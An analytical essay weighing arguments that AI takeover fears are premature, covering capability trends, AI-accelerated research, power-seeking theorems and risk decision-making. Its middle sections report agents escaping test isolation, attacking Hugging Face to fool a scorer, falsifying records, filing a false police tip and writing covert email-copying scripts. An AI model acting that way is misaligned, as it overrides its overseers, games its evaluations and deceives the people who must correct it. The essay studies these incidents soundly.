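In their article for *Communications of the ACM*, Dubhashi and Lappin were answering the idea of a singularity, a point at which AI systems begin to redesign themselves and soon leave human abilities far behind. They had four main technical reasons for doubting it:

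- The recent successes, such as recognising images and speech, were all in narrow tasks.
- Nearly all of these successes depended on large sets of labelled examples, and most of the world's data has no labels.
- None of the programs worked by improving itself.
- Chips had become exponentially faster, but AI had advanced only in irregular spurts.

These were fair descriptions at the time. Bundy pointed out in the same issue that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, still needed a person to move its pieces.

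Of the reasons for calling takeover fears premature, the narrowness of AI systems has weakened most. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claimed leading results for a single model in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. These are the company's own claims, and some scores depend heavily on how the test is run. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with special supporting software, but 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up. Even with the lower score, Astra is far more general than the single-purpose programs of 2017.

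Bundy had expected many different machines, each specialised in one thing. He was wrong about that, but he was right that machines' abilities would stay uneven, because intelligence isn't a single scale. But an AI system that was poor at philosophy could still be hard to control if it were very good at breaking into computers.

Language models largely avoided the need for people to label examples by learning to predict the next word in existing text, which itself supplies the right answer. But developers now also use reinforcement learning at a later stage of training. The system learns by trial and error from rewards, so it again depends on a reliable way to judge its work. This method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon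 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

The objection about self-improvement has partly failed. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman thought self-improvement was far from the core direction of AI research, according to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of sceptics' arguments by two of their critics. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, though people still direct the work.

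In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz gave a more theoretical reason. They thought that runaway self-improvement conflicted with what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how many steps a problem takes to solve. Some problems take too many steps for any computer, but human brains face the same limits, and the theory doesn't imply that machines can't exceed human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz also accepted that systems designing themselves could make large jumps in ability.

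Dubhashi and Lappin also complained that the fears rested on little more than logical possibility. They thought AI was too immature for anyone to assess the risk credibly, yet they judged the chance of a singularity exceedingly small for the foreseeable future. If nobody could assess the risk, they had no basis for a confident low estimate. They described current programs well, but they treated those programs' limits as a guide to the coming decades. No AI system in 2017 could have taken over, but people like Bostrom were warning about later systems.

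### Four links in a chain

The modern argument for takeover has several premises, and all of them have to be true. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a well-known version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which concerns the period up to 2070. Carlsmith has six premises, which reduce to four main claims:

1. **Capability:** developers will be able to build AI agents powerful enough to overcome human control, and will have strong incentives to do so.
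2. **Goals:** some of these agents will have goals that differ from what people intended.
3. **Power:** some of those agents will seek power over people in order to achieve their goals.
4. **Correction:** people will fail to stop them, and will lose control for good.

A critic can therefore accept three of the claims and still reject the conclusion. Objections in 2017 were mostly about capability. The evidence on capability has changed the most since then, so the strongest objections today are about power and correction.

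### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of the time horizon by giving the systems a large set of tasks that people have also done. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours may work much faster than a person, but it fails at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace somebody for a working day.

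METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks in a year.

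That projection assumes the trend will continue and the tasks resemble real work. The update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Researchers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they test AI on tidier problems than most jobs involve. Naam compares the charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. It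 also fell behind the projection in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman.

Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that an AI with a one-week horizon can do a week of ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence that AI can't become dangerous, because some dangerous tasks are easy to check. For example, an agent that tries to break into a computer usually gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded.

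Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a more basic objection. He has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because predicting text doesn't give a system an adequate model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. If he is right, progress may stall before AI can run a factory or a power station unaided. But developers could change their methods. An agent can also do a good deal of harm through computers alone, so his objection counts less against routes to takeover that don't require physical work.

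### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The fear of rapid self-improvement depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Suppose the first new generation takes a year to build, and every generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole series fits within two years. But if each generation needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes a year. If each needs three times as much, progress slows even though AI keeps making the researchers faster.

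The key question is therefore whether AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research. The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

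The table gives the main estimates from coverage of the report in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
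| The same score, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI would be responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the first row, and the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

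The score may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain may not speed up the whole company.

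Outsiders also can't check the most important evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

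Anthropic's own statements were a little more cautious. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Anthropic and METR therefore disagree much less than "not yet" and "about twice" suggest.

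The evidence shows that AI now helps with its own development, which Dubhashi and Lappin could rightly deny in 2017. It doesn't show that this will lead to runaway self-improvement, because we can't tell from a single measurement of speed how quickly the research is getting harder. People also remain in charge. Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

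### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI system can have the wrong goal without hating people. Developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, as with the hospital model that predicted costs instead of illness. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. A bad proxy makes a scoring model rank people wrongly, but it can lead an agent to change things to improve its score.

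The largest known example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by three outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to examine the records.

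The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already learned to produce the answers within hours, but the reasoning they wrote out as they worked shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for getting the answers in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

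The agents also divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents falsified some of the record of what they had done, though only on a small scale.

Thorstad thinks worries about mistaken goals rely too much on simple systems such as the tomato-watering agent. He argues that language models understand human values far better, so they should be less likely to follow an instruction to an absurd extreme. To illustrate this, he told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

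The July incident weakens this argument. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face lay outside their task and joined in anyway, so a model can know and say that an action is out of bounds without this reliably stopping it. But the agents were cheating on a test, which doesn't show anything close to the indifference to human life in Thorstad's cancer example.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the investigation's terms and restricted it to roughly the week of the attack, although the trouble had been building for two months. The three researchers had six days on the premises and far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the researchers, said this analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The main events are well documented,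 but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

### Other agents that went too far

The Hugging Face attack was unusual in scale, but other agents have also exceeded their authority. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed a total of five cases from July and August in which agents left test environments and reached outside organisations' systems. It also reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. That rate doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

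Some cases didn't involve tests of hacking. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected but wasn't sure that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

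If OpenAI's suspicion is right, the email case had a different cause from the Hugging Face attack, where agents were trying to pass a test. Together, these incidents are strong evidence that agents sometimes exceed their authority, but they are not evidence that agents share a hidden plan or that any of them wanted lasting control over people.

Developers can also reduce some of this behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test designed around a known failure may miss others. Live Science reports that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

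### Would a capable agent want power?

People who expect takeover often argue from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to cure cancer and one trying to win at chess could both use more money and computers, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off. So both might seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For a takeover to happen, agents would have to want so much power, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Finding power useful, or sometimes seeking it, wouldn't be enough.

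The best-known attempt to prove that agents seek power is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose theorems Thorstad examines. They define the power of a position s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that position onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being there now. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A position has more power if it leaves the agent better placed to achieve whatever its goals turn out to be.

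Turner and colleagues then prove that positions with more options tend to have more power. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three places where it could stay for ever. If it cares only about where it ends up, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it would avoid shutting down in three cases out of four.

Thorstad answers by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", which the agent can never leave but where it can move forever between harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, there are now 100 possible outcomes, and the agent's favourite is in Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100. By the same reasoning, most agents would go and count sheep, which would give designers an easy way to make agents safe. But if they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much the same,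 then we can learn little about what an agent will do by counting outcomes.

His deeper objection is that nobody picks an agent's goals at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and is horrified by the thought of robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. There being more ways to harm her than to help her doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out harmless, because his upbringing shaped his values. Training shapes an agent's goals in the same way, so to predict those goals we have to know how developers train agents and how well the training works.

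These are good objections to the theorems, but the incidents of 2026 raise a different worry. Agents at OpenAI sought access they weren't given in order to pass a test, and they also took over part of the company's own computing systems. This shows, without any theorem, that agents can seek power in a modest sense, and the behavior came from actual training rather than from goals chosen at random. It still falls far short of what Thorstad asks the argument to show, since the agents sought control of some computers for a few days and had no apparent interest in ruling anyone.

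Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive value because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until we know its goals. For example, a chess program and a cancer researcher would have different uses for a hospital. He adds that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that controlled nearly everything could achieve almost any goal, and the details of the goal would matter less.

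If Tarsney is right, Thorstad's objections are strongest for agents of limited ability and weaken as agents get more powerful, so the harmless record of weak agents is a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. But a powerful agent's values could still restrain it, as they do most people, and Tarsney's result doesn't show whether training will produce such values.

### Could people still stop it?

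The Hugging Face attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded to some earlier signs.

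This delay is the most worrying part of the incident for anyone who assumes, as Domingos does, that people will notice an AI system's mistakes and correct them. The company that built the agents took about a week to learn that they had attacked somebody, even though it had access to their written reasoning. Some agents had also falsified parts of the record that a human overseer would need.

Still, people did regain control. Activity on the message board dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' runs ended, and the agents had no apparent means of carrying on without OpenAI's computers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls what happened a "significant loss of control", and that seems fair. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous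 AI system. Takeover is a much stronger claim because the loss of control would have to last.

One of the investigators, writing in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", because more capable agents could hide their actions better and the next serious failure might not be visible in time. That is possible, but we can't judge from this incident how likely it is. The attack also gave other organisations a chance to prepare. Several American banks have since limited what their agents can access and how long they can run, moved passwords out of the agents' reach, and made plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. No bank has yet had such an incident, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

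The banks' reaction fits the most influential sceptical account of AI today, the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to spread. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that people can keep control through familiar means such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. In their view, a very capable system isn't necessarily powerful, because its power depends on what people let it do.

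This is a better argument than the technical objections of 2017, because it doesn't depend on AI staying narrow or weak. Its main difficulty is that the July attack involved a model that OpenAI had never released. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals doesn't protect anyone from agents that escape from the developer's laboratory, where the newest systems run first and often with fewer safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that laboratories should use the same familiar controls, and OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and isolation. They would still disagree with their critics about whether controls can keep up with the agents, and a few months of experience can't settle that question.

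### How far away is it now?

Estimates of how soon AI might automate its own development vary widely. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that simply extrapolating METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he grants that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but that it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion. Domingos's estimate for human-level AI ranged from ten years to a thousand.

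All of this makes it hard to keep treating takeover as a problem for later centuries, as Ng did with his remark about Mars, but none of it is a forecast of takeover. An AI system could do excellent research and have harmless goals, or it could have bad goals and be easy to switch off. Someone who wants to dismiss fears of takeover now has a stronger case by arguing that agents won't seek lasting control, or that people will be able to stop them, than by arguing that capable agents are far off.

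Forecasters have also made mistakes in both directions. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi also thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam thinks the scenario has run far ahead of reality. Zvi looks at how fast the models improve, and Naam looks at how long a real task they can finish. They could both be right if AI speeds up research by doing many short, checkable jobs while people handle the long and messy ones. In that case, AI development could keep accelerating for some time before agents could run a long project, or a takeover, without human help.

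## How can a small chance of catastrophe be weighed against frequent smaller harms?

Calling a fear premature means that people would do better to start worrying later. Whether that is true depends on how soon the danger could arrive and on the lead time of the defence. Let F(t) be the probability that the danger arrives within t years, and L the lead time. If work starts now, the defence comes too late if the danger arrives within L years. If work starts after a delay of d years, it comes too late if the danger arrives within d + L years. Waiting therefore adds this much to the chance of being late:

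F(d + L) − F(L)

Suppose a defence takes ten years to build, and the danger has a 5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and a 15 per cent chance of arriving within twenty. Waiting ten years before starting raises the chance of finishing too late from 5 to 15 per cent. If finishing too late would cost £100 billion on average, the extra ten percentage points add £10 billion to the expected cost. Waiting makes sense only if it is worth more than that, in money saved or in better knowledge of what to build.

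Better knowledge can also shorten the work. If people know enough after ten years to finish in four, the defence is ready in year 14 instead of year 20. If the probability rises evenly between years 10 and 20, the chance of being late is then 9 per cent, so waiting adds four percentage points instead of ten. Waiting adds nothing only if a ten-year delay shortens the work by at least ten years. That does happen. For example, if computers double in speed every two years, a calculation that takes thirty years on today's machine takes less than one year on a machine bought ten years from now.

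The table shows how much a ten-year delay adds under different beliefs about arrival, with a lead time of ten years.

| Belief about when the danger arrives | Late if work starts now | Late if work starts in ten years | Added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in any of the next 1,000 years | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Between 10 and 1,000 years, each doubling equally likely | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
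| Even chance within 24 years, at a constant yearly risk | 25% | 44% | 19 points |
| Almost certainly within ten years | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

The second row is one way to read Domingos's estimate for human-level AI. The third roughly matches a survey reported by Campanella (2024), in which the combined forecasts of nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would beat people at any cognitive task by 2047. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction from AI, would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away (*The Problem*, 2024). That puts their view somewhere between the last two rows.

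In the last row, waiting adds little because a defence that takes ten years to develop would almost certainly be late anyway. People who hold that belief should look for a quicker defence or try to slow AI down.

All these estimates concern very capable AI, which might never attempt a takeover. If it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking over when no defence was ready, the 15 points in the second row would shrink to 0.15 points.

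### Mars and the asteroid

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars works only if F(d + L) is close to zero. If he had been sure that nothing dangerous could arrive for a century, waiting ten years would have done no harm. But he told Splinter that he didn't know whether it would take hundreds of years or thousands. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer he wrote while at Baidu, he noted that most of AI's value still came from learning on labelled data. He hoped for progress on other methods, but said of a breakthrough that "none of us can predict when there will be one". If he can't predict the breakthrough, he can't rule it out for the next twenty years. Ng's timescale, taken as the even spread in the first row of the table, makes the expected harm from waiting small but not zero.

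Mars is also a convenient example because people would see overpopulation coming long before it caused trouble, and could prevent it quickly. Thousands of settlers would have to arrive first, anyone could count them, and a government could stop the next ship. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" is a good reason to put off worrying about a danger like that.

Stuart Russell answered Ng directly in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take. He also thinks Ng's analogy ignores the huge resources already going into building more capable AI. He suggests that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what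 people would breathe there.

Russell is right about lead times, but his asteroid is a convenient example because engineers would know when it was due and what they had to push. The economist Robin Hanson objected, in *Russell's Human Compatible*, that we are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of distant AI systems, and that Russell hadn't come close to justifying so large a request. In the terms used above, Hanson thinks early work would mostly be wasted and later knowledge would shorten L a great deal. His objection was serious in 2019, but it is weaker now that researchers can study agents that have broken out of their test environments, and Ng himself now sees useful engineering to do on them.

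A more careful argument for waiting relies on warning signs. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes "checkpoints" that lie on any path to extinction by rogue AI and would help to show when the risk needs priority. This approach is sensible if the signs come early enough. A checkpoint five years before the danger is too late if the defence takes ten years, so anyone who proposes waiting should estimate how long the response would take.

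### Will the solution arrive with the technology?

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) gives a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on AI being far away. He separates unsolved technical problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those we can't. In 2016 nobody could build a battery that would take an electric car 600 kilometres, but it was reasonable to expect one because designers only had to continue the same kind of work. There is no such reason to expect a time machine that could fetch a live Tyrannosaurus. Agar places the control of superintelligent AI in the first group. He thinks progress in AI will supply the solution, so delaying that progress would also delay the solution.

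His main reason is that AI won't gain the ability to act in the world all at once. The first AI agents will be clumsy. If one forms a bad goal, it will pursue it clumsily, people will notice, and programmers will correct it and try again, much as parents correct a child. As agents become more skilful, he expects a community of them to restrain any that turn unfriendly.

The agents of 2026 partly fit this account, since they improved by degrees and OpenAI got another chance after the attack on Hugging Face. But the company was slow to notice what its agents had done, and the agents were a poor check on one another, since hundreds of them joined in. Correction is also harder than Agar supposed. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code, but a modern AI system's goals come from its training, so there are no specific lines to rewrite.

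The comparison with batteries also leaves out timing. If a better battery comes five years after the car that needs it, drivers put up with a shorter range until then, but a method of control that comes five years after an uncontrollable AI system is too late to be useful. The reason to expect better batteries is also that many people are paid to work on them. Agar's argument is therefore a reason not to halt AI research, but not a reason to do without research on control. He more or less accepts this, writing that it is good that some people are concerned, though he compares them to people who worry about an alien invasion.

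Agar allows that some risk of extinction will remain, and compares accepting it to going for a jog. Running slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that morning, but the benefits make it worthwhile. However, a jogger risks only his own life, while AI companies would be taking the risk on behalf of everybody, including people who get little of the benefit.

### What the next pound buys

About 8 billion people are alive now, so a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone dies carries an expected loss of 80 million deaths, far greater than the harm from any benefits scandal. But a government can't use that total to decide where to spend its next £10 million, because the money won't remove the whole danger. It has to compare how much loss the £10 million would prevent in each area.

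Suppose the money would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in a million, averting 8,000 expected deaths. Comparing this with faulty benefit decisions requires a judgment about how bad a false debt is. If 1,000 households wrongly put into debt are as bad as one death, the money would have to spare 8 million households from false debts to do as much good. Robodebt affected about 433,000 people, so that would mean preventing roughly 18 schemes of its size. If 100 such households are as bad as one death, preventing two schemes would be enough.

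The comparison is even more sensitive to the one-in-a-million figure, which is invented. If spending £10 million lowered the chance by only one in a billion, it would avert eight expected deaths, and the benefits project would need to save 8,000 households to match that at the first exchange rate. An audit that caught Michigan's MiDAS system early could have saved several times that many, since the state made about 44,000 false findings of fraud. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the real one is zero. By contrast, an auditor can count the false debts a benefits office sends out before and after a repair.

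Each extra pound spent on a problem also tends to do less good than the one before. If very few people are working on it, the cheapest useful work has yet to be done. This holds for both dangers, and some of the cheapest work is on routine decisions, such as the spot check that could have caught the false contract values at Veterans Affairs. Repairs that save the government more than they cost, as the bail tool does in Ludwig and colleagues' calculations, don't take money from anything else, so a government should make them whatever it believes about takeover.

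### How far can anyone trust the probabilities?

People who publish a probability of catastrophe from AI rarely mean the same thing by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard way to calculate one. The figures below come from New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* and a 2022 forecasting tournament.

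| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | Over 95% | Extinction after people lose control of superintelligent AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, including through human misuse |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | Over 10% | AI killing everyone within ten years |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
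| Trained forecasters in the tournament | 0.38% (median) | The same |

Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ widely even for the same person. New Humanist gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 per cent within 30 years if AI is not strongly regulated, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives it as 50 per cent. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked each researcher one of three versions of the question. The first asked about AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and the second limited this to the next 100 years. The third, the only one close to a question about takeover, asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version.

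Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no similar cases of extinction by AI. A good theory could also justify one. Astronomers can work out how often a large asteroid should hit from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, but there is no theory of that kind for AI. That leaves only personal judgment, which varied widely in the tournament. After months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.

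We also cannot identify the best forecasters by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good except that they never give a probability below 1 per cent. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing reliably that the first is better would take something like a hundred million forecasts using the usual logarithmic score, or about a trillion using the Brier score.

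This is a strong argument against trusting anybody to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one in a million. It is weaker against larger errors, since by the same formula about ten thousand forecasts would be enough to detect a forecaster who never went below 10 per cent. Still, even a good record of forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

Some people try to get a better estimate by splitting the question into steps. Catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails, so they estimate the chance of each failure and multiply. Four safeguards that each have an even chance of failing independently would all fail about 6 per cent of the time. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that when we have no idea of the odds, the relations between the safeguards make the chance of catastrophe higher than it first looks. This could happen if whatever defeats one safeguard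 tends to defeat the others, in which case the 6 per cent could be anything up to 50. But if the list leaves out a safeguard, the estimate will be too high.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, reaches a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent and argues that averages mislead when the guesses behind them differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure the risk is 0.1 per cent but sees a 10 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. Their average is about 3 per cent, roughly thirty times the risk they think most likely. Bates is right that the average hides this, but it is still the correct figure for expected loss, because nearly all of that loss comes from the unlikely bad case.

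A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the good point that uncertainty weakens the forecasts on both sides. The essay claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast with no past cases to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted policies that would also do good if the risk were high.

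Another reader noticed that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the probability of doom, rather than the probability itself. There is excellent reason to spend money on a 1 per cent danger if a cheap measure would halve it, but none to spend it on a 50 per cent danger that nobody can reduce. It may be more useful to ask how a disaster could happen. An article in Scientific American also doubted the value of such forecasts for policy. It started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to wipe them out, and treated evidence against this as a sign of real extinction risk. That approach gives people something to investigate, but it could miss a takeover that left most of the population alive.

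### How low should the bar be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks critics of takeover fears have ignored this basic rule of safety. He was answering an editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

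Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100 launches. There had been too few launches to work out the risk from past failures, so they had to rely on judgment. Price argues that people who manage risks often have only rough, disputed probabilities and still have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

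Price suggests that AI that threatens the whole species should meet a safety standard at least as strict as that of commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, because airlines run tens of millions of flights a year and there may be only one superintelligence. But the trained forecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times higher than one in 10 million. Even if they overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it would still be 38 times higher than Price's standard allows.

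Weak evidence can be enough to take a danger seriously without justifying every measure against it. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so harmful, while a criminal court accepts that some guilty people go free because convicting the innocent is so bad. Price uses this to put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI, because a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a guess. Both can be right, since some measures need less justification than others. Paying some researchers to study how agents escape needs little, like giving a patient a heart scan, while banning a technology that many people want is closer to a criminal conviction. New Humanist adds that democracies have often adopted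 emergency powers when frightened, so a false alarm could itself do serious harm.

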